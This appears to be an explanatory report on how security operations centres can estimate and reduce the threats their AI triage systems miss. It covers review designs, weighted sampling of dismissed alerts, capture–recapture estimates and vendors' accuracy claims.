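In much everyday use, language models don't give analysts a verdict to defer to. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in one SOC asked language models. It found that the analysts mostly used the models as aids on demand, for example to explain an unfamiliar command, and made the decisions themselves.

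### Details missing from AI summaries

An analyst who reads only the AI's report has little chance of noticing what it leaves out. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested AI summaries with 18 security analysts at Google. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized the notes from each of 50 closed investigations. Analysts then read the original record and compared the AI's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time.

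In 211 comparisons of AI and human incident summaries, the AI left out important details in 73 (35%) and introduced factual errors in 89 (42%). The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 comparisons and the AI's in 83, so the human summaries also had flaws. About four analysts judged each incident, so the 35% is a share of comparisons, not of summaries. The model dates from 2024, and current models probably omit less.

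The analysts could notice the omissions because they had all the evidence in front of them in one record. Reading that record and both summaries took a median of only 3 minutes and 23 seconds. Triage is harder to check this way because the missing detail may be in a log that nobody searched.

Analysts in the study also corrected AI drafts. Two colleagues who had not taken part then compared the corrected drafts with the original human summaries, and preferred the corrected drafts in 77% of cases and the human summaries in 11%. But Kramer and colleagues also found that AI help made summaries more readable and consistent, so the preference does not show how many omissions remained.

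### What a wrong "benign" verdict does to a reviewer

To measure how far a draft misleads people, researchers have to show them verdicts that the researchers know are wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tested this with 167 security analysts from outside the organisation. Each analyst searched a queue of 25 emails for phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. A control group of 52 worked without any reference to AI. For analysts who saw the AI's verdicts, the researchers changed the verdict on some malicious emails to "non-malicious" and added a plausible reason.

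This design lets the researchers compare how often analysts catch the same email with and without false reassurance. It also accounts for threats that analysts cannot catch because the product under test closes emails it classifies as harmless before any analyst sees them. The researchers had one group review the whole queue and separately calculated what automatic closing would have done.

One of the trial's measures, the number of attacks found per minute, can favor an analyst who misses more attacks. Suppose a queue contains ten attacks. An analyst who finds eight in ten minutes scores 0.8 a minute, while one who finds all ten in 20 minutes scores 0.5. A SOC worried about missed threats should compare the share of attacks found before comparing speed.

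Outside security, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave people wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the study estimated that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed the advice 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%. People's performance in practice rounds had no clear effect on whether they followed it. People might defer to AI more on harder tasks, such as judging ambiguous alerts.

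Even moderate deference matters when the reviewer is the last check. In the invented SOC, the AI misses 10 of 50 attacks. Suppose an analyst who overlooks 20% of attacks reviews those ten alerts without seeing the AI's verdicts. If their errors are independent of the AI's, two attacks would get past both. If the analyst instead sees the wrong "benign" verdicts and defers to them on 18.2% of the attacks they would otherwise have caught, about 3.5 would get past both. If they defer on half, six would.

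This tendency to rely too much on automated output is called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it appears in fields such as aviation and medical diagnosis, and its strength varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests AI code auditors, also reviews earlier research on people, which found that asking them to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. The screenshots in the university SOC made checking easier, but only for the evidence the agent had gathered.

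### The time cost of blind and second reviews

In a blind review, an analyst investigates an alert and records a verdict before seeing anything from the AI. The best available estimate of how much time this takes comes from an earlier test by the university team, reported in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026). The team timed two of its researchers on eight real tickets. They worked through each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and changed the order from ticket to ticket. The averages below are calculated from the published times.

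| Order (four tickets each) | First pass | Second pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, then with the agent | 15.9 min | 6.9 min | 22.8 min |
| With the agent, then by hand | 10.0 min | 10.4 min | 20.4 min |

A fresh investigation by hand took about six minutes longer than a fresh one with the agent. Adding a full pass with the agent after the manual investigation made it about 13 minutes longer than using the agent alone. The added time would be less if the agent ran in the background and the analyst only had to compare the two verdicts. These figures are rough because each average rests on four tickets and the testers had built the agent.

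The tester worked much faster by hand when the agent had gone first, because the tester already knew the evidence. For the same reason, an analyst who reads the AI's report before checking the alert is not judging it independently.

An analyst who spends 15.9 minutes on each alert could judge about 30 in an eight-hour day, so the 9,500 alerts that the invented SOC dismisses would take one person about 315 working days. It therefore makes sense to limit blind review to alerts about the most important systems, where a miss would do the most harm. Escalating every alert that either the analyst or the AI flags also gives the SOC the lower miss rate of the either-flag rule described earlier, provided that the analyst can't quietly change the first verdict after seeing the AI's.

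Recording an analyst's verdict before and after they read the AI's explanation shows how the AI influences them. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) did this in an alert-triage experiment, logging each time a participant changed their first verdict after reading the explanation. On alerts with known answers, a SOC could separate the changes that corrected a mistake from those that introduced one.

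A faster arrangement is to show analysts the evidence before the verdict. The agent collects the records, and the analyst reads them and commits to a judgement before seeing the agent's conclusion. This would keep most of the time the agent saves, because analysts in the university SOC spent much of their shifts copying values from one tool to another. Those who used the agent most estimated a time saving of 30% to 50%. The researchers did not time this arrangement, and they would need to change their interface, which displays the agent's reasoning as the investigation runs.

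The analyst then reasons independently but sees only what the agent found. The screen should therefore list every search with its time range and mark those that returned nothing, so the analyst can decide whether to search again.

A SOC can also send disagreements to a second analyst, who should not see either of the earlier verdicts. In the university study, the second analyst would have reviewed seven tickets if only outright conflicts counted as disagreements, or 36 if every changed verdict did. At 15.9 minutes per ticket, that is about two hours or nine and a half hours over three months. A second model would be cheaper than a second person, but in ALERT-BENCH the separate AI Judge recovered none of the wrongly dismissed attacks.

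Reviewing only disagreements cannot catch any threat that the AI and the first analyst both missed. None of the 38 tickets that both considered benign would have gone to the second analyst. Judging all 38 blind would have taken about ten hours, which even a small SOC could spare once. A SOC with thousands of agreed dismissals could recheck only some of them.

### Local knowledge and lost practice

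People are most useful as checkers when they know something no tool records. One SOC manager in the interviews said a model kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like stolen data leaving the network. Someone who knows the backup schedule can resolve such an alert in seconds.

However, nearly all of these examples involve harmless activity that looked dangerous. There is much less evidence of analysts using local knowledge to catch attacks that an AI dismissed. In the university study, analysts raised only two verdicts, both of which the agent had already marked as uncertain. This may be because attacks are rare, or because few people look hard at reports that list no problems. Local knowledge can also mislead analysts, since an intruder's copying of data during the backup window will look normal to an analyst who expects traffic then.

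Analysts acquire this knowledge by handling routine alerts, the work SOCs most want to automate. Nath and colleagues warn that overseeing AI requires experienced analysts, while the AI takes over the entry-level tasks that give analysts their experience. One interviewee expected a generation of analysts who could not work without the models. The university SOC gave its agent to experienced analysts, but this only partly avoided the problem because most of its staff are students who stay for one or two years. If new analysts judged some alerts blind, they would learn to investigate without a draft to follow, though each alert would take about six minutes longer than with the agent.

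## Estimating how many threats were missed in live operation

A SOC that investigates only the alerts its AI escalates will calculate a recall of 100%, no matter how many attacks the AI misses. The invented SOC, whose true recall is 80%, would count the 40 attacks its AI escalated but not the 10 among the 9,500 alerts it dismissed.

Statisticians call this partial verification bias. In medicine, it occurs when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats it as a missing-data problem, because nobody knows the true condition of patients who never had the definitive test.

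The bias remains if the team checks a few dismissed alerts and simply adds them to the escalated ones. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, simulated software that searches medical records for patients with a disease. Reviewers checked every patient the software flagged but only a sample of the rest. Treating the checked patients as the whole group overestimated recall by 13 percentage points on average.

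The remedy is to count each reviewed dismissal as many times as the number of dismissals it represents. If a SOC reviews m of its N dismissals at random and finds c attacks, it estimates that it missed c × N/m. With E attacks confirmed among the escalated alerts, the estimated recall is

E / (E + c × N/m).

If the team reviews 300 of 9,500 dismissals, each one represents about 32, so one attack in the sample counts as 32 missed attacks.

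This works only if the team knows how likely each dismissal was to be chosen for review. If analysts reopen alerts because they seem odd, the team can't calculate the right weights. Tang and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by raising the odds of review by 20% for patients who had the disease. Even this biased the estimates and made the confidence intervals less reliable.

### How little 300 clean reviews prove

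Suppose the team reviews 300 random dismissals and finds no attacks. If a share q of all dismissals are attacks, the chance of finding none is about (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of its dismissals are attacks. With 9,500 dismissals, it could still have missed about 95 attacks. If it caught 40, recall could be as low as 40 / 135, or about 30%.

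In the invented SOC, a clean sample is also the most likely result, since 300 random reviews of the 9,500 dismissals have a 73% chance of including none of the 10 missed attacks. The estimate would then be zero missed attacks, when the true number is 10. If the sample includes one, the estimate is 32 missed attacks and a recall of 56%, which is also far off.

Showing that no more than 10 attacks were missed, and so that recall was at least 80%, would take about 2,260 reviews, none of which found an attack. The reviews would cost $113,000 at $50 each and take one person about 75 working days at 15.9 minutes each, the average for a manual investigation in the university team's timing test.

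The team can spread the work over time. If the 10,000 alerts are one week's work, reviewing 300 dismissals a week for eight weeks gives 2,400 reviews of 76,000 dismissals. If the reviews find no attacks, the upper limit on missed attacks is still about 95. The SOC has caught about 320 attacks in that time, so recall is at least 77%. This assumes that the model, its instructions and the kinds of attack stay much the same for two months. If the team updates the model halfway through, it has two smaller samples, one for each version.

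All these limits assume that the reviewer recognises every attack. If the reviewer overlooks 20% of attacks, the limit rises from 95 to about 118. If the reviewer tends to make the same errors as the AI and overlooks 60% of the attacks it dismissed, as in the earlier example of correlated errors, the limit is about 236. Reviewers should therefore judge the sampled alerts without seeing the AI's verdict, and search for evidence themselves.

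Tang and colleagues also tested their method on real medical records. Reviewers had read every chart, so the software's true recall for breast cancer that returned within three years was known to be 63%. When the researchers repeatedly sampled 125 unflagged patients to estimate recall, 95% of the estimates fell between 45% and 87%. Missed cases made up 1.7% of the unflagged patients, about 16 times the share of missed attacks among the invented SOC's dismissals, so a SOC would usually get an even less precise estimate from the same number of reviews.

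### Sampling risky groups more heavily

A team can learn more from 300 reviews if it knows where misses are likely. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 dismissals concern important machines or followed searches that returned nothing, and this group contains 8 of the 10 missed attacks. The team reviews 120 dismissals from this group and 180 of the other 8,500.

| Group | Dismissals | Reviewed | Each review represents | Missed attacks in the group | Expected in the sample |
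|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 120 | 8.3 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Other | 8,500 | 180 | 47.2 | 2 | 0.04 |

On average, the weighted total is 0.96 × 8.3 + 0.04 × 47.2, or 10, which is the correct number. The chance of finding at least one missed attack rises from 27% to 66%. The estimate is as precise as one from about 590 reviews chosen without regard to risk, so the team does roughly half the work.

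If the team ignored the weights, it would treat the risky group as typical. It would again estimate 32 misses from one attack in 300 reviews, even though an attack found in the risky group represents only about eight.

Sampling risky groups more heavily can leave a higher upper limit on the number of missed attacks when the reviews find none. With 180 reviews of the other 8,500 dismissals, the team could not rule out about 140 missed attacks there, compared with 95 in all under simple random sampling. A team that mainly wants to find mistakes should favour the risky group, but proving how few there are also requires enough reviews of the rest.

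The saving also depends on how well the team can identify risky dismissals. When Tang and colleagues used the software's own risk score to direct the reviews, errors in the estimates fell by only about 4%, even in simulations where the score was a strong guide. On the real records, the method did not consistently help. An AI's confidence may be an equally poor guide, because an attack that the AI confidently misreads goes into the low-risk group. Whether the AI retrieved any evidence may be a better guide. In ALERT-BENCH, about 18% of dismissals made without any retrieved record were attacks, compared with about 9% of the others.

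### Quality control in working SOCs

Some SOCs already review random samples of their work. The security company InfoGuard does this with AI-written analyses (Bortoluzzi, 2026, *AI Analyses in the SOC*). Software groups the cases by sensor type and criticality and selects some at random every calendar week, with higher quotas for critical cases. Reviewers work through a mandatory checklist, and a dashboard records the share of cases reviewed, the errors found and the time spent.

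The method follows ISO 2859-1, an international standard for judging a batch of goods by a sample. Bortoluzzi puts missed serious incidents in the worst of three error classes, with a very low tolerated rate, so that they cannot be hidden among minor paperwork errors. The SOC reviews more cases if too many batches fail and fewer after a run of good batches.

Relaxing the reviews is risky when errors are rare. In the invented SOC, there is a 20% chance that five consecutive weekly samples of 300 dismissals contain no attacks, even though the AI misses a fifth of all attacks. Bortoluzzi's article documents how InfoGuard's programme works but gives no evidence of how many threats its AI misses. The SOC would also need to reweight its results before calculating an overall miss rate, because critical cases have higher quotas.

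The samples can be small. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes an older programme of daily checks at Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems. Expel's staff reviewed 20 of about 500 alerts a day, and the day's work passed if they found no more than four defects. If one alert in 950 were a missed attack, the daily samples would include a missed attack about once every seven weeks on average.

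These checks were good at finding faults in the process, which are far more common than missed attacks. After reviewers noticed that analysts investigated Amazon cloud alerts in different ways, Expel automated part of that work. If a year of daily samples, or about 7,300 reviews, turned up no missed attacks, that would be enough to put the share of missed attacks below about 0.04%, provided that the reviewers were looking for missed attacks and not only for procedural errors.

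Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* now recommends having AI grade all of a SOC's work. This removes the uncertainty of sampling, but the grader may make the same errors as the AI it grades. A report that wrongly dismisses a threat can still meet some of the grading criteria, such as being clear and giving a documented reason for closing the alert.

Intezer, a company that sells AI triage, has analysts check a random 5% of all alerts every week. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) claims this gives a margin of error below two percentage points with 95% confidence. That is precise enough to measure overall accuracy but not to count rare misses, since 2% of the hypothetical SOC's dismissals would be 190 alerts. Dropzone AI, another vendor, tracks recall from sampled investigations but publishes no figures.

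### Attacks planted by the SOC's own testers

Reviewing randomly chosen alerts takes thousands of them because real attacks are rare. Testers can get by with fewer if they carry out harmless versions of attacks on the live systems and check whether the AI escalates the resulting alerts. If it escalates all 59 alerts from planted attacks, its miss rate on attacks like these is below 5% with 95% confidence. If it dismisses 10 of 50, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a plausible range of 10% to 34%.

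A final result of "missed" doesn't show whether the AI misjudged the alert or never received it. Suppose a tester uses a service account at 2:10 a.m. to copy a fake payroll file to an outside server. The tester records the time, machine, account and commands, and the team then traces the attack through the system.

| What the team looks for | What it means if this is missing |
|---|---|
| A record of the copying on the machine itself | Nobody collected the evidence |
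| The same record in the SIEM | The record was lost on the way or arrived in an unreadable form |
| An alert based on the record | No detection rule matched, or the rule failed |
| The record in the AI's search results | The AI did not retrieve the evidence |
| An escalation by the AI | The AI had the evidence but misread it |
| The right decision by the analyst | The reviewer missed the attack |

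The analysts and the AI should not know which alerts are tests, but one person on duty should, so that they can stop anyone from shutting down a payroll server in response to a test. Tests also need a fixed end time, after which the team reveals them and removes anything the testers left behind.

Picus, which sells attack-simulation software, reports that in its large-scale 2026 results, customers' systems logged 58% of simulated attacks but raised alerts for only 14%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*. At those rates, of 100 attacks, 42 would leave no record for an AI to find, 44 would be recorded without raising an alert, and 14 would reach triage. If the AI then dismissed a fifth of those 14, it would miss about three attacks.

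SecurityBrief US reports that performance issues caused 49% of the problems Picus found with detection rules, up from 24% the year before. The previous edition of Picus's report, described in Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*, covered more than 160 million simulations in the first half of 2025 and also found that fewer than one attack in seven raised an alert. Security software blocked some of the attacks that raised no alert, and a single simulated step may not warrant one. Even so, too few attacks raised alerts for a team to use an AI's recall on alerts as its recall on attacks.

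Planted attacks can be easier to recognise than real ones. Testers often use well-known tools with recognisable names, which a language model may have read about in training. They also often repeat the same few techniques and work on test machines with little ordinary activity to hide the attacks. Suppose the AI misses 20% of planted attacks but 40% of real ones. If it caught 40 real attacks, it missed about 27, but the miss rate from planted attacks would give an estimate of only 10.

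*SIR-Bench* (2026) bases its test cases on 129 patterns from past security investigations to make them more realistic. Where the original alert was a false alarm, the researchers carried out real attack actions in the same kind of environment, so the logs contain both the attack and the ordinary activity around it. A SOC could use this idea to make pairs of similar alerts, one harmless and one an attack, and test whether its AI can tell them apart.

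Another way to make planted attacks harder to detect is to give skilled attackers a reason to hide. In *StealthCup* (2025), teams of attackers pursue set goals on a realistic company and factory network while trying to trigger as few detections as possible. They can see the detections, which do not block them. The organisers record all network traffic and computer logs. The competition tests intrusion detectors, but the same recordings could later be given to an AI investigator. The competition bans tampering with the sensors, so it cannot show what happens when an intruder alters the logs.

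### Estimating the unseen from two lists

A SOC can also estimate how many attacks it missed by comparing the results of two independent searches. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. The larger the share of the second group that is tagged, the smaller the whole population is likely to be. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

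Suppose the AI's escalations lead to 40 confirmed attacks. A separate team searches the same logs for the same period without seeing the AI's results and confirms 30 attacks, including 24 of those 40, or 60%. If the team also found 60% of all attacks, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in the Gaza conflict, derives it from the assumption that appearing on one list does not change the chance of appearing on the other. If the two lists include shares p₁ and p₂ of n attacks, about n × p₁ × p₂ should be on both. Replacing p₁ with 40/n and p₂ with 30/n gives an expected overlap of 1,200/n, and setting this equal to 24 gives n = 50.

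Chapman's formula is a common adjustment for small numbers, which also gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common. Here it gives

(40 + 1)(30 + 1) / (24 + 1) − 1 = 49.8.

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different attacks, so about four are on neither list. With such small numbers, the usual 95% range is zero to about nine.

The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same attacks, which is likely when some attacks are easier to find than others. The table shows the total number of attacks there would be, given the same counts of 40, 30 and 24, if the two searches' results had a correlation of φ.

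| φ | Total attacks | Seen by neither |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4 |
| 0.28 | 60 | 14 |
| 0.39 | 69 | 23 |

The last value is the average correlation Kohli measured between the errors of nine language models on a reading task. If two AI investigators' errors were this correlated, the estimate of four would miss most of the unseen attacks. The team can't tell from the lists which row is right, because that depends on the attacks on neither list. A third search helps the team check whether any two searches overlap too much, but the estimate will still leave out attacks that all three are bad at finding.

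The Autoware code review provides a small test of the method because its researchers knew about 46 flaws from later repairs. Using only the two models' lists, Chapman's formula would have predicted four or five flaws that neither model found, compared with the actual seven.

Two other mistakes make the estimate too high. One is having the second team search only among the AI's dismissals, because the two lists then cannot overlap, however many attacks exist. The other is failing to notice that two reports describe the same attack, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is. In the example, three such failures would reduce the apparent overlap from 24 to 21 and double the estimate of unseen attacks from four to eight.

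*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) points out that researchers can make the two searches independent by using a random sample of the whole population as the second search. For a SOC, that means thoroughly reviewing a random sample of all alerts, both escalated and dismissed. But 300 random alerts out of 10,000 would include only one or two of the 50 attacks, so the team would still need thousands of reviews.

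Capture–recapture is therefore most useful where findings are plentiful, as with flaws in code. The overlap between two reviewers' findings can also be used to estimate each reviewer's miss rate. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses two inspectors who check the same items. If the first inspector finds 24 of the 30 defects that the second found, the first inspector's miss rate is about 20%, again assuming that their errors are independent.

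### Intezer's memory scans

Two vendors have published much larger sets of figures about missed threats. Intezer's figures come from customers whose alerts its own AI investigated. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), Intezer's summary of its 2026 report, gives totals of more than 25 million alerts and 82,000 forensic investigations of computers. Intezer searched the computer's working memory for malicious programs in some or all of these investigations.

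The Hacker News reports that 2,600 of the 82,000 scanned alerts involved active infections. In 51% of those cases, the customer's EDR (endpoint detection and response, software that watches individual computers) had already reported the threat as mitigated. That is about 1,326 cases, or 1.6% of the 82,000 alerts, which matches Schonberg's figure for the share of scans in which Intezer found an active infection behind a "mitigated" label.

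The 51% is not the share of "mitigated" labels that were wrong. Calculating that share would require the number of scanned alerts that carried the label, which neither account includes. About 2% of the labels were wrong if there were 60,000 such alerts, and about 13% if there were 10,000. If Intezer scanned mainly suspicious computers, the rate among all computers would be lower.

Some of the infections may also have been authorised tests. Intezer found programs in memory including Cobalt Strike and Meterpreter, which both criminals and hired security testers use. It is unclear from either account whether Intezer excluded such tests. Despite these limits, the scans provide a new observation because they read the memory directly instead of relying on the EDR's report. A SOC could scan a random sample of computers that its EDR or AI has marked clean and calculate the missing rate itself.

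Accounts of Intezer's other headline figure use different denominators. The Hacker News multiplies 450,000 alerts a year by 1% and gets "roughly 54" missed threats, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. According to Schonberg, nearly 1% of *confirmed incidents* began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational. That would give 54 threats a year if a typical organisation had about 5,400 confirmed incidents, or 1.2% of its alerts.

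Schonberg says that nearly 2% of endpoint incidents came from low-severity alerts, and also that 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real incidents. These statements sound alike, but in an organisation with 1,000 endpoint incidents and 100,000 low-severity endpoint alerts, the first would mean about 20 incidents and the second 1,900.

All these figures measure what a SOC would miss if it ignored low-severity alerts. They are calculated as if Intezer's own verdicts were correct, so they don't show what Intezer's AI missed. The Hacker News gives the AI's accuracy as 98%, but if 1.2% of alerts are real incidents, a system that dismissed every alert would be 98.8% accurate.

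### What 99.7% agreement leaves out

Stellar Cyber, which sells a security platform with automatic triage, reports that its AI analysed 138,475 alerts during customer trials, closed 64% as false positives and escalated 15%. The company calls the study independent. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* adds that the trials covered 124 days and the findings come from reports customers submitted at the end.

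As in the university SOC, an attack that both the AI and the analyst call harmless counts as agreement. If the AI closed 64% of 138,475 alerts, it closed about 88,600. Suppose one in 950 of those alerts was an attack, as in the invented SOC, and the analysts accepted every closure. The AI and the analysts would have missed about 93 attacks, and the agreement rate would be the same as if they had missed none.

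The disagreements could also include serious errors by the AI. At 99.7% agreement, the AI and the analysts disagreed on about 415 alerts. If these were mostly false alarms, they would have wasted a few days of work, but if they were attacks that the AI had closed, the analysts would have caught hundreds of threats it missed. Stellar Cyber's announcement does not give separate counts for the two.

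It is unclear whether the analysts judged the alerts without seeing the AI's verdicts. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, the product's documentation, describes a panel that shows the reasons and evidence behind each verdict, so an analyst using the product normally could read the AI's case before deciding. The announcement also says the product closes false positives before a person opens them, but it does not explain how analysts reached verdicts on those alerts or whether unopened alerts counted as agreement.

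Even the number of decisions is uncertain. ThreatCluster's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI Achieves 99.7% Accuracy in Security Alerts*, an automated news summary, reports 8,047 closures (64% of the AI's decisions) and 1,875 escalations. These numbers imply about 12,600 decisions, less than a tenth of the 138,475 alerts. An automated summary is weak evidence, but its two counts are consistent with the published 64% and 15%.

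A vendor's precision target leaves a similar gap. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes an AI set so that 98% of its "false positive" verdicts are correct on test data. At this setting, a new version recognised 64.8% of the false positives, compared with 21.8% for the old one. For every 1,000 harmless detections, the new version would therefore wrongly close about 13 real threats and the old one about four. The new version makes about three times as many mistakes because it closes about three times as many detections at the same precision.

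### After a miss comes to light

When a reviewer finds an attack among the alerts the AI dismissed, the team should first treat it as a live intrusion. It should also save the alert, the AI's searches and their results, and the versions of the model and its instructions to work out why the AI was wrong. Logs often expire after a few weeks, so waiting can make that investigation impossible.

The cause of a missed threat determines which other dismissals to reopen. In ALERT-BENCH, for example, the AI dismissed an alert after searching only for the one web address in it, and so missed the attacker who was guessing addresses. The team should then look for other dismissals, not just of web alerts, in which the AI's only search returned nothing except the original alert. If the cause was a missing log, the team should instead reopen every dismissal that depended on that log.

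Suppose the records contain 400 such dismissals. Reviewing them all would cost $20,000, so preventing a single $100,000 loss would more than cover the expense. Some of the damage from older attacks will already have happened, so the team should start with recent alerts and important machines. It should also search all its telemetry for the attacker's addresses, accounts and files, because the attacker may have reached machines that never raised an alert.

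The team can then change the rule that allowed the mistake. For example, the AI might have to search for all requests from the same sender over at least an hour before dismissing such an alert. Before using the new rule, the team should run it on the missed attack, the reopened alerts and a random set of past alerts to see how many more escalations it causes. If the reopened alerts include several attacks, the team should set some aside for testing only, because otherwise it may write a rule that fits just the cases it has seen.

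Bortoluzzi uses each error to correct the AI's instructions, a detection rule, the escalation guidance or an analyst's training, depending on the error. Schonberg describes the alternative, in which nobody investigates low-severity alerts, so missed threats never lead to better detection rules.

Attacks found by reopening similar alerts need a separate count. Suppose a random review of 300 dismissals finds one attack, and the team then reopens 400 similar alerts and finds five more. The random sample still gives an estimate of 32 missed attacks. Multiplying all six attacks by 32 would give about 190, but this would wrongly treat the reopened alerts as random, when the team chose them because they resembled an attack. The five extra attacks do prove that the system missed at least six. Once the new rule is in place, the old sample no longer describes the system, so the team has to start a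 new one.
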